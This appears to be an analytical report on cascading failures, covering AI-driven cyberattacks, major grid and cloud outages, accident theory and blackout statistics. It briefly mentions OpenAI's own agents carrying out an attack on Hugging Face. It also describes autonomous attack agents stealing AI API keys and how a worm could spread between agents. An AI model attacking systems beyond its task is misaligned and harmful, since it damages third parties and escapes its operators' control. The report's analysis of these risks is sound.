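IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes an FBI advisory of 13 November. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and energy companies, among others. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people.

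Another case in the advisory resembles the contagion in the network models. Attackers compromised application identities connected with ConnectWise Cloud Backup and tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI did not say how many attempts succeeded, but they show how many organisations a single trusted supplier can expose. Customers could have best protected themselves by limiting what the backup service's identity could do in their systems.

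Amazon set up decoy systems and, between 3 October and 5 November, recorded activity on them that it attributed to ARTEX agents with moderate confidence. Some campaigns searched for credentials to commercial AI models and used the stolen keys to fund further searches, so a company that leaves a model's API key exposed may be paying for attacks on others. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere.

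On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning. Since at least October, it had seen campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement in which AI tools performed several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement. Mynet's *FBI'dan yapay zeka uyarısı geldi* notes that people still direct these tools. The FBI did not name the victims or say how many incidents there were. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* adds that, according to the *New York Times*, American officials suspect hackers linked to China of using ARTEX to breach several government systems, including an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. US agencies have not publicly confirmed the Chinese link, and China denies it.

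The NCSC described a similar pattern in Britain. Since September, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with autonomous testing tools, some of which broke into systems or took services offline. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the tools mostly looked for systems open to the internet and tried weak passwords. The attackers exploited no new vulnerabilities. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the attacks had instead become faster, more persistent and less expensive, since attackers could use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers.

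Both agencies recommend ordinary precautions, such as restricting access and protecting internet-facing services. These are reasonable against attacks that rely on guessed passwords, but they do less to shorten response times. A company that reviews its alerts every morning may respond too late even if its software detects everything.

### Why nobody can calculate an incident rate

Incident records miss failures that nobody noticed or reported, as well as cases in which nobody recognised that an agent was involved. OpenAI has some of the world's most capable security staff, yet it did not connect its own agents with the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. A small company might never connect the two. The attack was also unusually noisy, so the cases that come to light may be those in which the agent made no effort to hide.

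The FBI has the same difficulty counting AI-assisted fraud, though that is a different crime. In 2025, it received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau accepts this figure may be too low, since many victims cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

Official totals are of limited use for measuring incidents involving agents. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026). It gave support in 337 of these cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures cover attacks of every kind, and the year ended the day before the period in which the centre saw attacks involving agents rise.

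Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many actions they take. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is a rare case with a known total, but those agents had a hacking task, so the 8% does not apply to agents that process invoices. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles by early November, but they could not tell how many belonged to criminals, and private installations would not appear in the count.

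Much of the evidence also comes from companies with something to sell or protect. Security companies publish scans and surveys that make their products look necessary. Companies that suffer or cause an incident choose how much to disclose. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page reconstruction, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier post. Neither company was obliged to give as much detail as the other.

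Early reports of an incident can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. The first reports on the Hugging Face incident described a single agent working over a weekend. Breached.company (2026) corrected both points in its coverage after more evidence appeared. By 26 August there were four accounts, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, the software supplier JFrog, and a joint investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. METR and Redwood worked on site and took no payment. The four accounts agree on the forensic evidence, which makes this by far the best-documented case of its kind. Most other cases rest on one company's account or one researcher's discovery.

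## Investigations of major infrastructure failures

Records are better for power grids and large cloud services than for AI agents. Operators log events to the second, and after a major failure an official body or the company usually publishes an account of what went wrong. The failures that investigators know best show contagion, common causes and load redistribution at full scale, often together, although they did not start with AI agents.

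### Two European blackouts

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, reconstructed the events in its final report (2007). The shipyard had asked for an earlier time than first planned, and E.ON Netz told neighbouring operators about the change only that evening. Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to be able to survive the loss of any one component. E.ON Netz did not run the calculation that would have shown its grid no longer met this rule.

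The current moved to other lines, including one between E.ON Netz and its neighbour RWE. The protection at RWE's end of that line was set to trip at a lower current than the protection at the other end, and E.ON Netz's staff had not allowed for this. When the line came close to its limit, they changed the connections at a substation to relieve it, without simulating the effect first. This increased the current instead. The line disconnected, others followed, and in under 20 seconds the European grid split into three parts.

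The western part, which stretched from Germany to Portugal, suddenly lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports. Many small power plants, especially wind turbines, disconnected themselves as the frequency fell, which deepened the shortage. Load redistribution had carried a local mistake across a dozen borders, but every country in the west had equipment that automatically cut demand when the frequency fell too low. This equipment cut off about 17,000 megawatts of demand, which stopped the cascade but left more than 15 million households without power. The operators reconnected the three parts within 38 minutes and restored normal supply in less than two hours.

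That defence failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, because the danger was excessive voltage. According to the October 2025 factual report by ENTSO-E, the successor to UCTE, power flows on the Iberian grid had swung back and forth twice in the half-hour before the blackout. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage. Just after 12:32, generators in southern Spain began to disconnect. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and tripped more generators. The grid lost more than 2,000 megawatts of generation in about half a minute.

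The automatic equipment cut off customers, as it had in 2006. Cutting demand helps when there is too little power, but it leaves lines lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further. The lines to France disconnected automatically, and three seconds later, at 12:33:24, the whole system collapsed. The disconnection kept the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe, apart from a brief loss of supply in a small part of France. Restoration relied on hydroelectric plants and on power from France and Morocco, and took until after midnight in Portugal and about four in the morning in Spain.

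ENTSO-E calls the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal the first known blackout from a cascade of rising voltages. The Spanish government's inquiry blamed both the grid operator, for scheduling too few plants able to control voltage, and power companies whose plants did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have. The operator and the companies have each put most of the blame on the other.

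### A faulty update and a missing address

Early on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to an instruction in the update to check a 21st item of data when the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list, which crashed Windows. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it, and CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch.

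CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart, so somebody had to start each one in safe or recovery mode and delete the file by hand, which took some companies days. The same update crashed each machine directly, a common-cause failure, so disconnecting the computers from one another would not have helped. Sending the update to a few thousand machines first would have prevented most of the crashes, but CrowdStrike did not release this type of update in stages.

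The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with an error in the automatic software that keeps a database's address up to date. AWS rents out computing power, and many of its own services store their records in this database, called DynamoDB. Programs use the address to find it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that two copies of the software were working at the same time in Virginia. A slow copy overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old list as out of date. After that, no program could find the database, although it was still running.

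AWS restored DynamoDB's address in under three hours, but many customers had trouble for about 15. The service that starts new virtual servers also stopped working, because it tracks its physical machines in DynamoDB. When it recovered, new servers went into use before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks failed and removed working equipment from service. Banks, games and messaging apps around the world lost service, including some whose owners had never knowingly chosen the Virginia data centres. A customer could have bought servers, storage and networking from AWS as separate products without realising that they all depended on one database in one region.

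### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 combined a common cause with load redistribution. It began in the gateway, the layer of servers that receives users' connections and passes them to services such as email. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that most services can switch to the other when one has trouble, but Exchange Online, the email service, can use only one.

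In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix with a hidden defect on the gateway servers. The defect made tasks queue for the same lock, a mechanism that lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. The queue was worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores competing for the lock. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, as saying that the company's load tests had tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

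Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company's final account, lists three conditions that exposed the defect. First, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were out of service, which alone gave each of the others about 16% more work. Second, about 15 hours before the outage, a routing fault in the eastern United States caused traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, to move automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Third, traffic in North America reached its daily peak. According to Microsoft, the gateway could normally have handled all three together.

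As servers stopped responding, the traffic management software sent their users to the remaining ones. This usually hides a fault from customers, but this time it triggered the defect on more servers. Once more than 80% had failed, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its usual share of the traffic. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, the software moved traffic to other regions once North America had no capacity left. Partitions inside the gateway should have contained the failure. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that they failed to do so because of what Lamanna called a separate issue.

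Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used traffic records from broadband providers to trace the cascade from outside. It found that Exchange traffic collapsed first in Santiago and Chicago, then in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. By 17:52 UTC, traffic had also collapsed in London, Brazil and India. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

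| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams moves to the gateway shared with Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | Customers begin to lose service, by Microsoft's reckoning |
| 17:33 to 17:52 | Exchange traffic collapses from the Americas to Europe and India |
| 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that servers are missing and that demand has not surged |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the gateway |
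| About 11:20 | Exchange traffic begins to recover |
| 16:10 | Customers have service again |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The start time Microsoft gave is more than an hour before the collapse Infoblox measured. Both may be right, because the gateway could have lost servers for an hour while the others took on their work, and then failed almost everywhere in 20 minutes, as in the model where servers share a load equally until they pass a limit.

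Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to the other gateway and recovered early, except for features that needed Exchange data, such as calendars. Exchange Online had to wait for repairs. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, so engineers wrote a new update. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to service.

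The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, long enough to affect a working day in every time zone. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper records. The outage also disrupted courts in Singapore and the Philippines. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put the losses at about $7 billion, though an estimate made so soon after the event can only be rough. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, could not reach work data, and the connectors that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's products read Microsoft mail returned errors.

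Email delivery was one loosely coupled part of the system, and it held up well. Email servers keep a message they cannot deliver and try again later, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Business customers eventually received every queued message, but some delayed messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired.

### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Retrying saved the email but made it harder to restart the servers. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and others, 2021) uses the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger has gone because the system's own reaction sustains it. That reaction is often retrying, in which programs that get no answer resend their requests.

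Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and its users send 800. A brief fault stops all the answers, and every program repeats its request once, which raises the load to 1,600 requests a second. Engineers repair the fault, but the service is now so far behind that its answers arrive after the programs have stopped waiting. The programs treat these late answers as failures and try again, so the load stays at 1,600 even though users are still making only 800 new requests a second. While the retries continue, the service can recover only if new requests fall below 500 a second, because each one is sent twice. Somebody has to turn users away, add a great deal of capacity or stop the retries. Bronson and others therefore regard this loop of timeouts and retries as the root cause, rather than the trigger, because almost anything could have set it off.

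The AWS outage fits this description. After AWS repaired the database's address, the service that starts virtual servers tried to reconnect to all its physical machines at once. There were so many that each attempt timed out before finishing and was queued again. AWS calls this congestive collapse. The service did not recover until engineers limited its incoming work and restarted parts of the service, about three hours after the original fault was fixed.

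The evidence is more mixed for Microsoft. Infoblox calls the outage metastable and has good data on the retry loop. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above their expected level as phones and email programs kept trying, while responses fell about 73% below theirs. Lamanna confirmed that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned. But the defect was on those servers until the engineers removed it, and a server that had locked up needed a restart regardless of traffic. Responses also did not recover when attempts eased overnight. The retries clearly prolonged the outage, but nobody has shown that they could have sustained it without the defect.

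Microsoft had faced a similar problem a year earlier, in October 2025, when a faulty configuration disabled many servers in the network that delivers content for its Azure cloud. The uneven load on the remaining servers spread the problem to previously unaffected regions. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that Microsoft restored the service in phases to avoid overloading it. This precaution shows a known danger of restarting, but it is not evidence of a metastable failure, because the servers recovered as Microsoft restored the old configuration.

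### The American air traffic stop

On the afternoon of 13 November, while Microsoft was still clearing its backlog, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. The FAA was replacing old copper telecommunications lines with fibre, and its contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Travel Noire (2026) summarises the account that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When one returned on 13 November, the fibre line had an undetected defect. The technician continued despite configuration difficulties, and excessive traffic flowed through the backup copper line.

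Older equipment elsewhere in the network became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, as well as several that handle approaches. This traffic was easier to stop than the load that overwhelmed Microsoft's servers, because no controller or pilot needed it, while Microsoft's load was real demand from users who had lost their usual server. AVweb's *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the network became stable after L3Harris isolated El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had done similar work about three weeks before. The published accounts contain no evidence that the overload sustained itself once the source was gone, so there is no reason to call it metastable.

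The FAA also limited the harm while the fault continued by keeping aircraft on the ground, which reduced the number that depended on an unreliable network. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The ground stop lasted from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time (The Vanguard USA, 2026), but its effects lasted much longer because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though not all of them because of the stop.

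The cause remains in dispute. Bedford told Congress that "we had a bad installation". L3Harris attributes the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router, and said on 30 November that it had asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that it had received no such request, and had earlier said its routers "did not fail". L3Harris also denies withholding network logs, saying FAA officials could read them at its headquarters from 14 November. On 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the FAA's supervision.

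The two failures happened a day apart, which led many people to suspect AI. *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents as causes of its outage, and that Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the FAA's. The mechanisms that Microsoft and the FAA have described don't require AI.

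### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. Interactive complexity and tight coupling make this possible. In an interactively complex system, components can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening. Perrow used "normal" to mean that the accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

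Perrow argued that the usual remedies, such as backups and safety devices, can make matters worse because they add components that interact in new ways. Tightly coupled systems need central control so that everyone follows a rehearsed response at once, while complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, and an organisation cannot easily have both. He concluded that society should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power, and redesign others to be simpler or more loosely coupled.

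Microsoft's outage is good evidence for Perrow's point about backups. One safety mechanism moved Teams to a second gateway, and another then moved users from failed servers to healthy ones. The first increased the load on the defect, and the second may have spread the failure beyond where it began. CrowdStrike's failure supports Perrow less well. A single wrong number caused it, and it was enormous because there were millions of copies. Perrow would have called this a component failure accident, which better testing can prevent. E.ON Netz could also have prevented the 2006 disturbance simply by running the N−1 calculation.

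Critics doubt that normal accident theory can be tested, because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and an analyst who knows that a system has failed tends to find plenty of both. Andrew Hopkins, in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), disputed even the theory's founding example. A similar fault had occurred at another plant 18 months earlier, and the warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Hopkins therefore attributed the accident to poor management of information, which a company can improve.

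A group at Berkeley asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes two of them, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, which the group called high-reliability organisations. They seemed to have escaped Perrow's contradiction by following the hierarchy in quiet periods and shifting authority to whoever knew most about the problem when the pace rose. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt a landing. People checked each other's work, trained constantly, and were praised for reporting their own mistakes.

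Lamanna said the failed component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to an internal Microsoft memo quoted by IBTimes UK. A high-reliability organisation would have treated many of those failures as warnings, though it might still have missed this particular defect, which was only four months old.

The Berkeley group studied organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, which weakens its evidence. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental detonation and looked highly reliable. He found a series of near-accidents, some caused partly by safety measures, and found that officials had strong reasons to play them down. A clean record may therefore be the result of good practice, luck or poor reporting.

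### Leveson's search for missing constraints

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides of this debate confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers specified, but an accident can happen even when every component is reliable. She and three colleagues also questioned the Berkeley group's examples in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide spaces between aircraft, so it does not show that good organisation can overcome tight coupling.

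Nancy Leveson's method, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first states the constraints that would have prevented the accident, such as "never send traffic to a server that cannot carry it". The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram showing which software, engineers, managers and regulators control each process and what information comes back to them. For each controller, the analyst asks which constraint it should have enforced, what it did, and why that seemed right given the information available. A controller can go wrong by failing to act, acting when it should not, acting too early or too late, or stopping too soon or continuing too long.

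Applying this method to Microsoft's outage identifies causes beyond the July defect. The traffic management software had to keep users connected, and it treated any server still responding as able to accept more work. This was wrong once every server carried the same defect. No constraint limited how much traffic could move at once or stopped it from crossing into other regions. One level above the software, the engineers who approved the July change relied on load tests that left out the machines most at risk, so they had no feedback that could have warned them.

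An overload at the software-hosting company GitHub in August 2026 shows a similar gap in feedback. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's explanation that one small program reached its limit but the system did not add capacity because the scaling rule monitored a different program beside it. The failure spread until four load balancers were full and many users could not log in.

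This approach also makes the dispute over the FAA's routers less important. The installation could have been bad and the two types of router incompatible even if each router worked according to its own specification. Nothing limited how much traffic a newly connected site could send to old equipment, and several organisations could have imposed such a limit.

The method's weakness is that an analyst can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented the accident, and can name more as the control structure extends to managers and governments. The method does not estimate how likely each missing constraint was to matter, so it is better for suggesting what to examine than for deciding what to fund. But it directs analysts to causes that somebody can act on, unlike Perrow's conclusion that the accident was normal.

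### What investigators can and cannot establish

Investigations are most reliable in establishing the sequence of events. ENTSO-E could trace a collapse that took seconds because it had precisely timed logs from many sources, and outside measurements such as the broadband data can confirm or correct a company's account. Investigators can often establish the mechanism as well, by reproducing a defect or simulating a grid. Their conclusions about what would have happened under different conditions are less certain. Microsoft's claim that the three operating conditions would have been harmless without the defect is plausible, but the company has a stake in the findings of its own investigation.

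During the Microsoft outage, blogger Nick Heer (2026) wrote in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World* that a company that sells AI tools for software development will find it hard to persuade people that AI played no part in its own failure. He offered no evidence that AI did play a part, but his doubt is a reason to want outside access to the records, as METR and Redwood Research had in the Hugging Face case.

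Companies also change their accounts of a failure. Lamanna first attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report attributed it to planned maintenance. He also applied the figure of more than 80% to the gateway's servers in general, while the final report applied it to those in North America. Hochstein wished that GitHub had called its quick explanation preliminary and published a fuller one a few weeks later, because gathering the information for a good analysis takes time.

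Hindsight distorts even a careful investigation, because knowing the outcome makes the clues that point to it stand out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each outcome had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%, even though he asked them to judge from the account alone.

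On 12 November, the July change was not the obvious suspect that it looks like now. Daily Maverick's *Microsoft scrambles as Outlook inbox goes dark* (2026) follows the explanations Microsoft gave during the outage. The company first suspected heavy demand, then found that servers had dropped out, and then suspected the component that checks whether servers are healthy. It had looked for a recent change and found none. That evening it announced a gradual recovery, but about two hours later it admitted that restored servers could fail again. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and diagnostic data was scattered across several systems. A judgement of their decisions should start from what they could see in those chats.

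Public data collected during an outage can also mislead. Many of the figures in the news came from Downdetector, a website that counts user complaints. In *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, Kehoe reports that complaints about Google's Gmail also rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because people whose emails to Outlook users bounced blamed their own provider. Kehoe, who works for Downdetector's owner, does not treat these complaints as evidence that Gmail had failed.

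The choice of cases also introduces error, because investigators study failures that became famous, and these are mostly large and recent. Several failures close together can also seem connected when they are not. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the FAA, the payroll company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US National Security Agency all had outages. Gulf News' *Microsoft, FAA, and Chase outages highlight vulnerabilities in critical systems* found no evidence of a common cause.

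The conditions behind a famous failure can also be routine. Microsoft describes failovers like the one on 12 November as part of normal operations, and servers are often out of service for maintenance. The defect had been present through three months of daily peaks. An engineer who reads only the outage report might conclude that failovers are dangerous and remove them, although they may have prevented many more outages than they caused. To find out, the engineer would need to count the successful failovers, which nobody investigated because they worked.

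## Statistics of past disruptions

Researchers have records of hundreds of events for some kinds of disruption, such as blackouts. For other kinds, they can compare affected companies with similar companies that were not affected.

### The losses NotPetya passed on

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that made a computer's data unreadable and spread across networks by itself. The attackers had planted it in accounting software that Ukrainian companies used for tax reporting, and it reached multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) measured how far the harm spread beyond the infected companies.

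The researchers searched companies' filings with the US financial regulator and checked more than 4,500 newspaper articles by hand. They found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia, including the shipping company Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. They then used a commercial database of supply relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies.

They compared each customer, before and after the attack, with companies of similar size in the same country and industry that had no such link. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment differ only in that one ships with Maersk and the other with a rival. Maersk's customer did nothing to attract the attack, and the two groups' profits had followed similar trends before 2017, so the comparison is good evidence that the attack caused the later difference in profits.

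Annual profits at the infected companies' customers, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. A typical company's profits were about 5% of its assets. The researchers found no significant effect on the infected companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers, so this cascade mostly stopped after one step.

Customers with one to four suppliers in the infected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Losses were also larger when the infected supplier spent heavily on research, which Crosignani and colleagues treat as a sign that its products are hard to replace. Customers coped by using up cash and drawing on bank credit at higher interest rates, and did not cut jobs or investment. They might have fared worse in a recession, when credit is harder to get. Within six months they had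 taken on 13 to 15% more new suppliers in the affected industries than the comparison group, and in 2018 they became more likely to drop the infected supplier.

The total in dollars is much less certain. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' losses at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight infected companies reported. Their table of company averages yields $7.3 billion if each customer's profit fell by 1.3%. A fall in profit equal to 1.3% of assets would be far larger, about $118 billion a year across all customers. That figure is also implausible, because the largest customers account for most of it, while the estimate gives every company equal weight. The four-fold ratio, which the 2023 journal version repeats, is therefore a poor guide to what another attack would cost.

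Companies' losses from NotPetya also suggest that segmentation may limit damage. The attack cost the advertising company WPP only about $15 million, partly because its computer systems were not fully integrated. The food company Mondelez, which had about 1.6 times WPP's assets, lost $180 million.

### How fast worms spread

Researchers can measure how fast a worm spreads by monitoring a block of unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a sudden surge in traffic to them usually comes from infected machines searching for others to infect. For *Code-Red* (2002), Moore, Shannon and Brown monitored a block containing one in every 256 internet addresses. For *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues combined data from several networks.

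| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double at first | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Machines infected | 359,000 in under 14 hours | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes |
| Microsoft's patch | 23 days earlier | About six months earlier |

Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried. Slammer fit in a single packet of data and did not wait for replies, so only network capacity limited its speed. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which is 10 hours at Code Red's speed and under two and a half minutes at Slammer's. In practice, Slammer took longer because it clogged the networks it spread through.

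Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but protected almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the congestion alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

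People were also slow to patch their machines when they had weeks to act. Every day from 24 July 2001, Moore, Shannon and Brown tested 10,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected. The number with the patch rose by about 1.5% a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage and a prediction that the worm would return on 1 August. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned as predicted. Many owners probably did not know they had software that needed the patch, since the worm attacked web server software that was running unnoticed on ordinary office computers.

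A worm that guesses addresses would find fewer victims today. Home routers and built-in firewalls usually block unsolicited incoming connections, and the Windows firewall has been on by default since 2004. The newer addressing system, IPv6, also has too many addresses to search at random. At Slammer's peak rate of 55 million attempts a second, trying every address in one standard IPv6 subnet would take more than 10,000 years.

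Most personal computers now install updates automatically, but companies often delay them, as many reportedly did in 2017 for fear of breaking their software. Patching also did not fully protect against NotPetya, which could steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones. Automatic updates can themselves make many computers fail at once, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

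None of these changes would do much against a worm that spreads between agents, because it would travel through contacts and channels they already use. Its speed would depend on how often the agents exchange messages. If each compromised agent infected another every minute, the worm would reach 75,000 agents in about 16 minutes.

### Why giant blackouts are not freak events

American power companies must report any disturbance that cuts off more than 300 megawatts or 50,000 customers, so the records go back decades. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of these records. They estimate that blackouts of at least 100 megawatts in the western grid averaged about 1,500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 4,500 megawatts. The largest was 30,390 megawatts. If sizes followed a bell curve with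 that average and spread, a blackout this large would happen about once in three billion years.

The sizes have a heavy tail, which means that the probability of an event falls only slowly as its size grows. The usual description is a power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the share of blackouts larger than *x* is

(*m*/*x*)^α

If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare. Carreras and colleagues estimate α at 0.98 for the power lost in western blackouts. They would expect about 243 of every 1,000 recorded blackouts there to exceed 1,000 megawatts and 18 to exceed 10,000 megawatts.

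The largest blackouts are rare, but they can do more total harm than the more common medium-sized ones. Carreras and colleagues assume in their main estimate that larger blackouts also last longer, in which case blackouts above 1,000 megawatts cost about 12 times as much in total as those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts. If cost is proportional to size, the ratio is closer to 3. The lower ratio may be more accurate, because Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no significant correlation between size and duration, although the records of duration are poor.

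Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. Carreras and colleagues calculate that the average blackout size in a single year would fall within 500 megawatts of the long-run average only 15% of the time. A low average in one year is therefore little evidence that the grid has become safer.

In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) found the same problem in the local networks of five American utilities. Their estimates of α ranged from 0.73 to 1.47, and four were 1 or less. A power law with no upper limit has an infinite average when α is 1 or less. Real costs have a limit, but four of the utilities would still need at least 100 times more data to estimate the average cost of a large blackout as precisely as the average logarithm of that cost. Ahmad and Dobson recommend using the average logarithm instead. They advise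 against using the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, which Nagaraj and Lee apply to populations of agents. If losses from agent failures are also heavy-tailed, supervisors could not estimate that average loss from a short record.

### Objections to the power law

Several curves look alike over the range of sizes observed so far. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, tested 24 data sets, including American blackouts. For blackouts, it could not rule out a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, or an exponential distribution, which would make giant blackouts vanishingly rare. Hines, Apt and Talukdar later used a larger data set and removed small events, which companies report unevenly. The power law then fitted far better than a Weibull curve, a more flexible form of the exponential, but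 this comparison does not rule out a log-normal distribution.

The estimate of α also depends on where the tail begins. For the number of North American customers cut off, Carreras and colleagues get 0.82 by starting at 90,000 customers. Hines, Apt and Talukdar get 1.14 by starting at 291,000, after adjusting for population growth. The theoretical average number of customers cut off is infinite under the first estimate but finite under the second. The power law is a poor fit for the power lost in eastern blackouts. In Europe, *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found only moderate support for it in two of three measures over seven years.

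These uncertainties matter most when extrapolating. Hines, Apt and Talukdar calculate that a blackout of 186,000 megawatts would occur in North America about once a century, using an α of 1.2 ± 0.1. Across that margin, the same formula gives a once-a-century blackout of anywhere from about 125,000 to 300,000 megawatts. But a log-normal curve, like a power law, can produce many more very large blackouts than a bell curve, so the case for preparing for them does not depend on the power law being exactly right.

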